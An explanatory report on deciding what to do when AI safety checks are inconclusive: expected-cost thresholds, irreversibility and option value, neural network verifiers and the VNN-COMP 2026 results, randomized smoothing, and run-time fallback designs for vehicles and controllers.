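How much testing is enough depends heavily on the starting odds. Kaur calculates how many clean prompts are needed to decide whether a model's harm rate is 1% or half that, if an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay. The answer is 915 when starting from even odds, and the same formula gives 142 for the example's odds of 1 to 49. For a harm rate of 0.01%, the figures are about 92,000 and 14,300. A developer who can't justify the lower odds therefore needs more than six times as many clean prompts.

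Waiting for evidence also has drawbacks. When health economists estimate the value of a longer drug trial, they subtract the cost of running it and, as *An Efficient Method for Computing Expected Value of Sample Information* explains, the health benefits that patients miss if approval has to wait. They also consider approving the drug while the research continues. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* recommends withholding approval when it would be hard to reverse or would make further data harder to collect. Releasing an AI system to the public can make further data easier or harder to collect, because release produces far more data than any laboratory test but also removes the pressure on the developer to finish the test.

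AI agents that make this choice may not pick the option with the highest expected value. Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, let four models from OpenAI and Anthropic request a safety report before deploying a system. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and requesting the report deducted 0, 10, 30 or 60. If every missed problem led to a failure, a model maximising its expected score would have requested the report at two of the four deductions when the chance of a problem was 10%, and at all four when it was 70%. Raising the chance from 10% to 70% increased the share of reports requested by at most 21 percentage points. Raising the severity of the possible problem had a much larger effect, increasing the share for OpenAI's o3 from 15% to 89%, although the points at stake stayed the same. The models nearly always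 explained their choices in terms of expected value.

### Harm that cannot be undone

So far we have treated releasing a system as a single bet. Release is a better bet if the developer can withdraw the system once it does harm. If withdrawal isn't possible, the developer has a reason to wait.

Suppose there are two periods, the second worth 90% as much as the first, and let *B* and *L* be the benefit and loss in one period. Suppose first that using the system reveals any danger within one period, and that the developer can then withdraw it. A safe system provides its benefit in both periods, while an unsafe one does damage only in the first, so the threshold rises from 9.8 to 9.8 × 1.9, or 18.6.

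Now suppose that the release is permanent, but a period of laboratory work would reveal the danger. Releasing at once yields 1.9 × [(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*], and waiting yields 0.9 × (1 − *p*)*B*. Waiting is better when *L*/*B* is above 9.8/1.9, or about 5.2. When the ratio is between 5.2 and 9.8, releasing at once has a positive expected value but is still worse than waiting, because it gives up what economists call option value, the value of being able to decide later with better information.

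These cases simplify a model from *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024), in which wider use of AI makes harm more likely to be discovered. Gans concludes that learning from use generally favours faster adoption, while learning in the laboratory favours waiting if adoption is irreversible. Even an irreversible release can be worth making on a small scale when the odds are slightly against it, because people can learn from it.

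What an inconclusive result should trigger therefore depends largely on what the developer can undo. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one whose weights people have downloaded. Switching off a model also doesn't retrieve data it has leaked. The choice also depends on how quickly harm appears. If a danger takes two years to appear, a developer who monitors the model for six months gains almost nothing from being able to withdraw it.

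An inconclusive result could also trigger a pilot, which is a middle course between full release and none. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, treats a limited trial as a way to learn while keeping the larger decision open. It also repeats a warning from earlier work that a sequence of decisions is not automatically an option. The decision-maker needs a credible right to act later, a limit on the possible loss, and a real decision still to come. A pilot therefore doesn't qualify if the system could do unlimited damage, and a block on release has no option value if nobody is working to resolve it.

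*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) extends the idea of a pilot to a whole technology. In its model, people learn both from use and from the passage of time, and scaling up is irreversible. The policy with the best guaranteed outcome caps how far a firm may scale up in each period, and the regulator adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) also finds that gradual adoption is best when society learns about the risks over time.

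### When nobody knows the numbers

All this requires estimates of *p* and *L*. Nobody can estimate them with much confidence for a new model that has a small chance of doing enormous harm, and many developers and regulators prefer a fixed default to a calculation.

They have good reasons. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors. The person doing the calculation may also have a stake in the answer. A developer who receives all of the benefit but bears only a tenth of the loss would fail open until *L* reached 98*B*, ten times the level at which society would want a block. And there is no agreed way to weigh some harms against benefits. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) proposes a way of scoring deployed language models that weighs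 ordinary mistakes against benefits but caps the probability of severe ones, such as a serious clinical error, however large the benefit.

A fixed limit can also protect against the worst case. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) studies a regulator who doesn't know how a firm will learn about the dangers of its research. A tax with a hard quota gives the best guarantee, while some more flexible policies do arbitrarily badly in the worst case.

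The objection to defaults is that they rest on the same guesses without stating them. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) compares three ways of deciding when a program should abstain: assigning a loss to each abstention, capping the error rate among the answers it gives, and requiring it to answer a minimum share of cases. The paper proves that all three lead to the same kind of strategy, in which the program abstains when the expected loss from answering is above a cut-off. A developer who uses one of the other two methods to avoid assigning a loss to abstention has still set one implicitly. In the example, anyone who releases the systems that pass and blocks the inconclusive ones is acting as if *L* were between 9.8 and 882 times *B*.

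A cap can also have consequences that its author didn't intend. Suppose a regulator allows at most 0.5% of released systems to be unsafe. The unsafe share is 1.0% under failing open and 0.1% under failing closed. To release as many systems as possible within the cap, the regulator would release every system that passed and about 40% of the inconclusive ones, chosen by lottery. A regulator who finds that absurd wanted to limit the risk of each system rather than the unsafe share of all released systems.

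Decision rules that don't use probabilities still involve a guess. One popular rule is to minimise the worst regret, which is the largest gap between the result of a decision and the result of the best decision. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses this rule to choose a fixed way of dividing a laboratory's computing power before anyone knows how well safety research works. For a single system, the regret from releasing it if it is unsafe is *L* and the regret from blocking it if it is safe is *B*, so a developer who must either release or block it blocks whenever *L* exceeds *B*. The expected-cost rule gives the same answer if *p* is 50%. A rule that considers only the worst outcome, as strong versions of the precautionary principle do, goes further and blocks anything that could conceivably do net harm.

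Sometimes the hidden guess is easy to accept. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator who caps the monthly risk of an irreversible loss of human control over AI without knowing how productive safety research will be. In one scenario, the cap reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. The 75% is the judgment of a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, and Gan declines to convert the risk and the lost value into a common unit. But accepting the trade only requires believing that the catastrophe would be worse than losing about a fifth of the value of those services (0.13/0.67). If the same sacrifice reduced the risk by a hundredth as much, the catastrophe would have to be worse than losing 19 times the value of those services, and many people would still accept the trade.

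A default is well supported when it gives the right answer across the whole range of plausible guesses. Suppose that between 2% and 10% of systems are unsafe, the ratio for an inconclusive result is between 1 and 5, and the pass rates are as before. The threshold for blocking inconclusive systems is then at most 49, and the threshold for blocking those that pass is at least 162. Anyone who puts *L*/*B* between 49 and 162 can fail closed without more precise estimates of the other quantities.

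Catastrophic losses fall outside that range, and the usual argument for failing closed then also applies to systems that pass the check. If *L* is 10,000*B*, it is right to block both the inconclusive systems and the 883 that passed, since one of those 883 is unsafe. Releasing the systems that passed would be justified only if the check passed fewer than 0.44% of unsafe systems instead of 5%. A developer who cites catastrophe as the reason for failing closed should therefore worry at least as much about the check's false negatives as about its inconclusive results.

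### When blocking costs lives

Some AI systems prevent deaths, so blocking them can cause deaths too, though discussions of safety tend to picture *B* as profit or convenience. In medicine, patients routinely stay on a worse treatment while a trial collects data. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models when to publish AI systems for anyone to download, subtracts both a yearly loss from delay and the harm that builds up before release.

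By Waymo's figures, if a regulator had kept its driverless taxis off the road and people had driven those miles instead, there would have been about 55 more crashes causing serious injury or death. Suppose the regulator had seen an inconclusive result and put the chance that the cars were unsafe at 9.3%, as in the example. A block would have saved more people than it harmed only if unsafe cars would have crashed at about ten times the human rate over the whole distance, without anyone taking them off the road. Since an operator would probably notice the problem much sooner, the case for failing open, or at least for a pilot, looks strong. People who think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one can give *L* more weight, but they would need a large factor to reverse the answer.

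The same reasoning is much weaker for most new language models, because *B* is the gain over whatever people would use in the meantime. A user who has to wait three months for the next model can usually keep using the previous one, while a patient with no other treatment may lose everything by waiting.

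## When a neural network verifier returns "unknown"

A neural network verifier checks a whole set of inputs at once, whereas testing covers only the cases somebody runs. The user gives the verifier a trained network, a set of inputs, and a property the outputs should have. For an image classifier, the property might be that the classification stays the same when each pixel value changes by up to 2/255. The verifier returns "proved", "violated" with a counterexample (an input that breaks the property), or "unknown", which here includes running out of time.

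A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it always reaches a verdict given enough time. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) call sound but incomplete methods "conservative" and note that these methods may decline to certify a network even when no counterexample exists.

In practice, complete verifiers return "unknown" too. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes one leading tool, PyRAT, as complete for networks built from ReLUs, a very common kind of artificial neuron. A year later, PyRAT had 20 seconds for each of 1,080 problems on small ReLU networks and left 33 unsettled (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

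### From bounds to a proof

A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a tiny network with one input *x* between −1 and 1, two ReLUs that both receive *x*, and the output

$$y = \mathrm{relu}(x) - \mathrm{relu}(x) + 0.5.$$

The property is *y* > 0. It is true, since the two ReLUs cancel and *y* is always 0.5.

The simplest verifiers use interval bound propagation, which computes a range for each neuron, layer by layer. Each ReLU here outputs something between 0 and 1, so the lowest possible output seems to be 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5 and the highest 1.5. That range includes negative numbers, so the verifier returns "unknown". The method treats the two neurons as independent, but they share an input, so one cannot be 0 while the other is 1.

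Better methods keep track of how each neuron depends on *x*. Between −1 and 1, relu(*x*) is never below α*x*, for any slope α from 0 to 1, and never above (*x* + 1)/2. Using the lower bound for the first neuron and the upper bound for the second gives

$$y \ge \alpha x - \frac{x+1}{2} + 0.5 = \left(\alpha - \tfrac12\right)x.$$

With α = ½ this becomes *y* ≥ 0, which is much better than −0.5 but still falls just short of *y* > 0. The tool α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, automatically searches for good slopes of this kind. Other tools use zonotopes. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines a zonotope as all the points reachable from a centre by moving a limited distance along each of several fixed directions. The usual zonotope bound for this network is also 0.

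Splitting the problem at *x* = 0 resolves the "unknown" result. When *x* is negative, both neurons output 0, so *y* = 0.5. When *x* is positive, both output *x*, so *y* = *x* − *x* + 0.5 = 0.5. The verifier must keep the linear terms to cancel them, because intervals alone still give −0.5 to 1.5 on the positive half. With intervals alone, it would have to cut that half into three pieces. Cutting every input's range into three is infeasible for a small colour image with 3,072 inputs, because the number of pieces would have 1,466 digits.

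The leading verifiers often split on neurons instead of inputs, a procedure called branch and bound. The verifier picks a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative, treats the two cases separately, and computes new bounds for each. It discards the cases where the bounds prove the property and splits the rest again, while also searching for counterexamples. It has a proof once no cases remain, but returns "unknown" if time runs out first.

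With *n* undecided neurons there can be 2ⁿ cases, though good bounds usually eliminate most of them early. One standard set of 186 problems is about ACAS Xu, a family of 300-neuron networks that tell aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. The first attempts at these problems took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

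Better methods won't eliminate every "unknown". Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no algorithm can be fast on every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. One benchmark in the 2026 competition uses logic puzzles, where the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies a list of conditions. The benchmark converts each puzzle into a network that has a counterexample exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on all networks would also be fast on all such puzzles. The theorem concerns the worst case, however, and four tools solved all 100 puzzles in the benchmark.

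### The 2026 competition

The regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks, each problem consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. Thirteen tools took part, up from seven the year before.

| Tool | Problems settled correctly | Share | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 93.8% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 92.1% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 79.4% | 0 |
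| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 78.2% | 94 |
| Bright | 2,048 | 60.7% | 0 |
| NNV | 1,991 | 59.0% | 0 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 52.7% | 1 |
| n2v | 1,677 | 49.7% | 0 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 46.2% | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 46.0% | 14 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 40.9% | 58 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 16.6% | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 7.5% | 955 |

Some teams skipped benchmarks that their tools could not handle, so the unsettled problems include some that a tool never attempted. The wrong answers include "violated" verdicts without a valid counterexample. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. An error of this kind is less dangerous than a false "proved".

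The results also allow a rough estimate of how an "unknown" changes the probability of a violation. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, looks for counterexamples, computes bounds with linear terms, and stops without branching. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs, compared with the winner's 1,982. If the winner's answers are correct, SuperSimple failed to settle about 73% of the true properties and 15% of the false ones. The ratio from Bayes' rule is then about 0.2, so an "unknown" from this tool lowered the probability of a violation, from about 37% for all the properties to 11% for those it left unsettled.

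The ratio was very different on SoundnessBench, whose networks were built to have counterexamples that the usual search methods have trouble finding. SuperSimple proved 11 of the 14 properties that other tools proved, but found none of the 45 counterexamples that the winner found. An "unknown" was therefore nearly 5 times as likely when a property had a counterexample as when it held, which makes it a warning on this benchmark. A developer can't apply the ratio from ordinary networks to ones that somebody may have tampered with.

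### What the scoring rewards

A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and "unknown" scores 0. A tool that is right with probability *q* should therefore answer only if

$$10q - 150(1-q) > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q > \frac{150}{160} = 93.75\%.$$

The expected-cost rule applies here too, with points in place of costs. NeuralSAT fell below the threshold on one benchmark, where it gave 963 right answers and 86 wrong ones. Although 91.8% of those answers were right, it scored −3,270 points, which counted as zero. If it had returned "unknown" in place of all 94 of its wrong answers across all benchmarks, it would have come third overall instead of fourth.

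The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, Ladner and colleagues put the burden of proof on the one that reports a violation, which must produce a valid counterexample. A false "proved" therefore earns 10 points unless some other tool exposes it. If the chance of exposure is *d*, answering "proved" pays whenever

$$q > 1 - \frac{1}{16d}.$$

If a wrong "proved" is certain to be exposed, a tool needs to be more than 93.75% confident for answering "proved" to score better on average than answering "unknown". If the chance of exposure is one in four, that threshold falls to 75%. If the chance is below one in sixteen, the tool would gain by answering "proved" every time.

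A benchmark of vision transformers excludes images for which an attack found a counterexample, and its designers warn that it may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers. The verifier ACT returned "proved" on all 200 problems, while the next best tool did so on 123. ACT may be better at transformers, but on another benchmark, where the leading tools found eight violations, it found one of them and gave seven wrong answers.

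The scoring also treats a false "proved" and a false report of a violation alike. A developer deciding whether to deploy a network should treat the false "proved" as worse, because it can lead to the release of an unsafe network, while anyone can check a reported violation by running the network on the counterexample.

### Counting timeouts as failures

Researchers often summarise a classifier's robustness by its certified accuracy, the share of test images that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved that no small change to the image alters the result. If the verifier times out on an image, that image counts as a failure.

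For another benchmark in the competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers to be easy to verify and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 queries, or 5%. The rate varied by network from 1.3% to 14.3%, and two networks trained on the same images to resist changes of up to 2/255 had the highest rates.

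| | CNN-7 | Wide CNN-7 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on unaltered images | 83.54% | 85.37% |
| Certified accuracy | 66.04% | 60.28% |
| Timeouts | 6.58% | 14.33% |
| Accuracy if every timeout hid a true property | 72.62% | 74.61% |

CNN-7 is ahead by almost six points if timeouts count as failures, but the wide network is ahead by two if every property that timed out is true. If the same share of timed-out properties were true for both networks, the wide one would be more robust once that share exceeded 74%. Nobody knows the share. In the competition, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of 60 problems drawn from the six networks, and the property was true in 27 of those 38, or 71%. But the 38 included easy problems, and the share may be different among the unsettled ones.

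Of the three pairs, only this one changes order between the two ways of counting. Still, it shows that certified accuracy depends on how easy a network is to verify as well as how robust it is, and a better verifier could reverse a ranking without any change to the networks.

How easy a network is to verify depends partly on how its designer wrote it. The tiny network above always outputs 0.5, and a verifier would have no trouble if it were written as just that constant. A tool called ReluSplitter does the reverse, rewriting a network into an equivalent one that is harder to verify. Two networks with identical outputs can therefore get different verdicts, and a developer who fails closed would release one and block the other.

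A developer can defend this because nobody can vouch for the wide network on an image where nobody can prove it safe, however robust it may be. That is a reason to prefer CNN-7 for deployment, but it doesn't show that CNN-7 is more robust.

### Randomized smoothing and "abstain"

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the inside of a network. It adds random noise to an input many times, runs the network on every noisy copy, and returns the class that comes up most often. Cohen and colleagues proved that if the top class has probability *p* > ½ under noise of standard deviation σ, no change to the input smaller than

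$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared components.

The proof shows that, among all networks consistent with *p*, the easiest to fool is one whose boundary between the classes is a straight line at right angles to the change. For that network, a change of size *s* lowers the top class's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *s*/σ), which stays above one half as long as *s* is less than *R*.

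Nobody can compute *p* exactly, so the procedure estimates it. It uses 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and another 100,000 to calculate a lower confidence bound on *p*. If the bound is above one half, the procedure returns the class and the radius, with at most a 0.1% chance that the certificate is wrong. Otherwise it returns "abstain". This is the kind of test described earlier for failure rates, with the limit set at one half.

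More samples reduce the number of abstentions. When the procedure only had to predict the class of images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it abstained on 12% of them with 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Certifying a radius takes far more samples. Even if all the copies agree, 200 samples can't certify a radius above about 1.8σ, and a radius of 4σ takes roughly 100,000. Certifying each ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds, and *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 of them would take more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. Newer methods stop sampling once the answer is clear, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes.

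An attacker can also cause abstentions by altering an input until the top two classes are nearly tied. Failing closed blocks such inputs, but it also lets the attacker block legitimate ones.

How researchers should count abstentions depends on what they are measuring. *Robust Privacy* (2026) reports them when it measures certified robustness, because hiding them would overstate the guarantee. When it measures resistance to attack, it makes the classifier always return an answer, since otherwise an attack might fail only because the classifier abstained.

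Smoothing works on much larger networks than verifiers can handle. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) applied it to two 8-billion-parameter language models that classify network traffic as harmless or malicious. With noise on every feature of the traffic, the models abstained on up to 68% of cases. With noise only on the features an attacker can set directly, such as packet sizes, the rate on the same dataset fell to 8%. Li attributes much of the improvement in certified accuracy to training the models on the narrower kind of noise. The certificates cover small numerical changes to the traffic data, a much narrower guarantee than one about everything a user might type.

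### Four ways to settle an "unknown"

A longer time limit is the safest remedy, because extra time can't make a sound verifier wrong, but it is slow. The 2,994 timeouts in Kaulen's experiment had already used 832 hours of computing, and doubling the limit could take another 832. If each additional undecided neuron doubles the work, doubling the time lets the verifier handle one more.

A second tool helps most when the first is not among the best. PyRAT settled 1 of 45 problems about recognising traffic signs, while α,β-CROWN settled 36. Somebody who already uses α,β-CROWN, the winner, has less to gain, because another tool settled more problems on only two of the 24 benchmarks. One of those was the transformer benchmark on which ACT's 200 proofs are hard to check.

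The developer must also decide how to combine the two tools' answers. If a proof from either tool is enough, a bug in either can let an unsafe network through. If both must agree, the developer gets only the proofs that both tools find. Agreement is weaker evidence when tools share code, as SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN do.

**A smaller set of inputs** makes the bounds tighter. On the tiny network, plain intervals prove *y* > 0 at once if *x* stays between −0.4 and 0.4. The proof doesn't cover other inputs, so the developer needs another safeguard for them. A developer can easily shrink the set until the proof is useless. One benchmark tests whether a robot's vision system keeps recognising an object when the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Three tools settled 99 of its 100 problems, but a real robot's camera moves much further.

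**Training the network to be verifiable** addresses the cause of "unknown" results but reduces accuracy. The CNN-7 trained to resist changes of 2/255 classifies 83.5% of unaltered images correctly, and the verifier timed out on 6.6% of images. The same design trained to resist changes of 8/255 classifies only 57.2% correctly, but the verifier timed out on just 1.3%. After retraining, as after any repair, the developer has to repeat the other tests.

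### When "proved" is wrong

A developer who treats "unknown" as a failure is relying on the verifier's "proved" results to be correct, and they can be wrong even if the method is sound in theory.

Rounding is one reason. Many verifiers treat numbers as exact, while computers round the result of every calculation. In the tiny example, the best bound without splitting was exactly 0, so a slight upward rounding error would have changed "unknown" to "proved". PyRAT's developers say it accounts for rounding on ordinary processors, but they don't say this about the graphics processors it uses for larger networks.

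The competition had trouble with rounding. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the problem's rules, so two tools could give opposite answers and both be correct. In 2026 the inputs had to satisfy the rules exactly. If the output was off by no more than 0.0001, the tool got its points, but its counterexample could not refute another tool's proof.

Verifiers also have bugs. NeuralSAT gave 86 wrong answers on one benchmark and 8 on SoundnessBench, where it settled only 27 of the 60 problems correctly. Bugs don't always depend on how carefully people wrote the code, or on whether people wrote it. Vibecheck's two developers had Claude Code write it over two months, and it came second with no wrong answers.

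Some tools return "proved" without a proof. SobolBox samples the network's outputs, searches for the extremes, and reports the property as proved if the extremes it finds stay within the limits. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". NNV and n2v can fall back on statistical methods that give only a probabilistic guarantee. A developer who requires a proof needs to know which method produced the verdict.

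A proof may also be of the wrong property. SafeNLP, the benchmark of 1,080 problems on which PyRAT left 33 unsettled, tests small networks that recognise certain kinds of sentence, such as a user asking whether a chatbot is human. Its designers reworded each sentence in several ways, used a language model to turn the versions into lists of 30 numbers, and drew a box around them. A proof covers every point in the box, but a rewording that nobody thought of may lie outside it. The box also contains points that may match no sentence, so some of the violations that the two leading tools found in 662 of the 1,080 boxes may never occur in use.

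Proof-producing verifiers deal with the bugs by recording how they divided the problem and why each piece is safe, so that a separate, much simpler program can check the record. For the tiny network, the record would be the split at *x* = 0 and the two calculations that give 0.5. An error in the search can then produce a false "proved" only if the checker misses it. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require such records from every entrant. Checking them takes extra time and doesn't show whether the property was the right one. It catches rounding errors only if the checker allows for the deployed network's arithmetic.

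### How large a network can be

Size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the properties set for it. The same tool settled only 123 of 200 problems on the vision transformers, which have fewer than 80,000 parameters and share their basic architecture with language models. The designers had left out the easiest problems, but they had also simplified the networks to make verification possible.

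Researchers have begun to verify parts of GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) check whether simpler networks that researchers use to interpret GPT-2 match the layers they stand for. They work one layer at a time because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". They could combine the results into a proof about the whole model only if the outputs allowed by each layer's proof fit within the inputs covered by the next layer's proof. At one layer, the proof still covered a set of inputs about five times too small.

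*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends its analysis to the whole of GPT-2, but only for very small changes to the numbers that represent each token (a word or part of a word). The changes are only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the original is the only real prompt the analysis covers. The results for the whole model also depend on an error estimate obtained by sampling, with a safety margin added. The researchers looked for counterexamples in 450 cases and found none, which is reassuring but is evidence from testing rather than proof.

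On a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, their method certified 41.1% of cases, while attacks and random sampling failed to break 90.9%. That left about half the cases neither proved nor refuted, after roughly 45 minutes each.

A proof about everything a user might type is much further away. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length, and that a sound verifier that can only query the model must, in the worst case, try them all. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts. Whoever runs the verifier would also have to state the property mathematically, and nobody has a mathematical definition of a harmful answer.

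If developers had to prove a language model safe before releasing it, they could not release any. For now, the requirement makes sense only for small networks, such as aircraft controllers, or for small parts of a larger system. SafeNLP's designers suggest using verified networks to filter what users send to a chatbot. Their networks have about 4,000 parameters each, and the two leading tools settled all 1,080 problems on them. The proofs cover the filter but not the language model that turns each sentence into the numbers the filter reads.

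## Blocking an action that cannot be verified in time

A developer can run a verifier overnight on an undeployed network, but a moving car needs its next manoeuvre whether or not the verifier has finished. At 120 km/h, the car covers 33 metres every second. Blocking the manoeuvre doesn't stop the car, and stopping it in a motorway lane could cause the crash the check is meant to prevent. A system that fails closed at run time therefore needs a fallback, an action already known to be safe that it takes when it blocks the proposed one. Pek, Koschi and Althoff give a motorway example in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, where the fallback is to swerve onto the hard shoulder.

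### Verifying each plan together with its ending

Nobody can check every traffic situation beforehand. Pek and colleagues count about 10⁸² of them with only ten other vehicles, five lanes and 20 possible values for each measurement. Their alternative is online verification, which checks each motion plan while the car is driving. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describe a cycle that repeats several times a second:

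1. An ordinary planner proposes a path, assuming that other road users do what they are most likely to do.
2. The verifier computes every place that those road users could legally reach in the next few seconds.
3. It finds the last point on the proposed path from which the car can still get to safety, and plans a safe ending from there.
4. If the path up to that point and the ending both avoid all those places, the car may start on the path.
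5. If the next cycle produces no verified plan in time, the car continues with the old plan and carries out its ending.

The proof that this works is by induction. The car starts at a standstill, which is safe. When it is following a verified plan, either the next plan passes and replaces it, or the car still has the current plan's safe ending. That ending remains valid while no new plan has passed, because it already allowed for everything other road users could legally do. The car can return to normal driving as soon as a new plan passes.

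An ending must leave the car in a state it can keep up indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place or following another car at a safe distance. If the car ahead can brake at least as hard, that distance is

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} - \frac{v_b^2}{2a_b} + v\,\delta,$$

where *v* and *a* are the car's speed and braking, *v_b* and *a_b* are those of the car ahead, and δ is the reaction time. Suppose both cars are doing 50 km/h, the car ahead can brake at 5 m/s² and the reaction time is 0.3 seconds. If the car behind can brake at 4 m/s², it needs a gap of about 9 metres. If its designer allows only 3 m/s², for the passengers' comfort, it needs 17, and the verifier will reject many more plans in dense traffic. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes the same trade-off and settles on 4 m/s² as a compromise.

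The time a check takes depends on the traffic. Gruber and Althoff note in *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* that a busy junction may have more than 100 road users, many of them pedestrians and cyclists. Their verifier first computes the area each one could reach if it could set off in any direction at top speed, which takes almost no time. If the car's path avoids all of these overestimated areas, the path is safe. Otherwise, the verifier shrinks the areas by adding more realistic models for as long as time allows. Running out of time can therefore block a safe plan but can't cause an unsafe one to be approved.

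Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, call this guarantee "legal safety". Another driver who breaks traffic rules can still hit the car, and the guarantee depends on the sensors detecting every obstacle in view.

### How often the car would have fallen back

Pek and Althoff tested the method on recordings of a person driving a BMW through commuter traffic near Munich. They treated the driver's steering and speed at each moment as the proposed plan and checked whether the verifier would have approved it. In the drive with the most interventions, the verifier rejected 101 of 6,157 plans, or 1.64%. The researchers then examined each rejection by hand.

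| Reason for rejection | Number | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the car ahead | 26 | Justified |
| Too much uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Justified |
| Pedestrian stepping into the road | 3 | Justified |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the model | 33 | Unjustified |
| Numerical failure while planning the ending | 14 | Unjustified |
| Another car driving off the edge of the map | 7 | Unjustified |

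The 18 rejections for uncertainty are inconclusive results, and blocking those actions may be right even if the situation was not dangerous. Counting them as false positives would raise the unjustified share from 53% to 71%. Even so, the fallback kept unjustified interventions mild. The longest would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by about 30%. By the earlier reasoning, a block this mild is worth making even when danger is quite unlikely.

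These results come from a human driver's choices, so an automated planner that kept its distance might trigger fewer interventions. No collisions occurred in a separate set of 127 experiments on a test vehicle, some of which used a planner that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture applies the same idea to machines in general. Normally, a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified runs the machine, and a decision module hands control to a simpler backup while the backup can still recover. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2021 introduction to the field, gives the example of Auto GCAS, which stops aircraft from flying into the ground and has a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre as its backup.

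The original design requires a backup controller that has been proven safe, which is hard to build for a complicated machine. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement by checking each sequence of backup commands at run time and storing the last one that passed. If a check takes too long, the machine switches to the stored sequence. A car might then pull over and stop, a drone go to the nearest emergency landing site, and a group of fast aircraft fly in separate circles until a person can intervene.

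Mehmood and colleagues point out that a decision module could achieve safety simply by rejecting every new command, so they also measured how much theirs interferes. When 12 simulated robots crossed a circle simultaneously, it rejected 10 proposals, and all the robots still arrived without colliding. They also tested it with neural networks from the ACAS Xu family, described in the previous section, adapted to more than two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other, while the run-time check kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With four, the networks alone were safe but forced wide detours, and the run-time check allowed more direct routes. A check based on the actual situation can thus be both safer and less restrictive than a cautious rule fixed in advance. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, a 2026 paper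 on switching between controllers, likewise treats a switching rule that is safe but still allows good performance as central to the design.

### Shielding in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A shield stops it from trying unsafe ones. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an early version from 2018 in which the agent ranks several actions and the shield carries out the highest-ranked one it can verify. If it can't verify any of them, the shield substitutes a safe action. Other shields adjust the proposed action to the nearest safe one, or hide unsafe actions from the agent.

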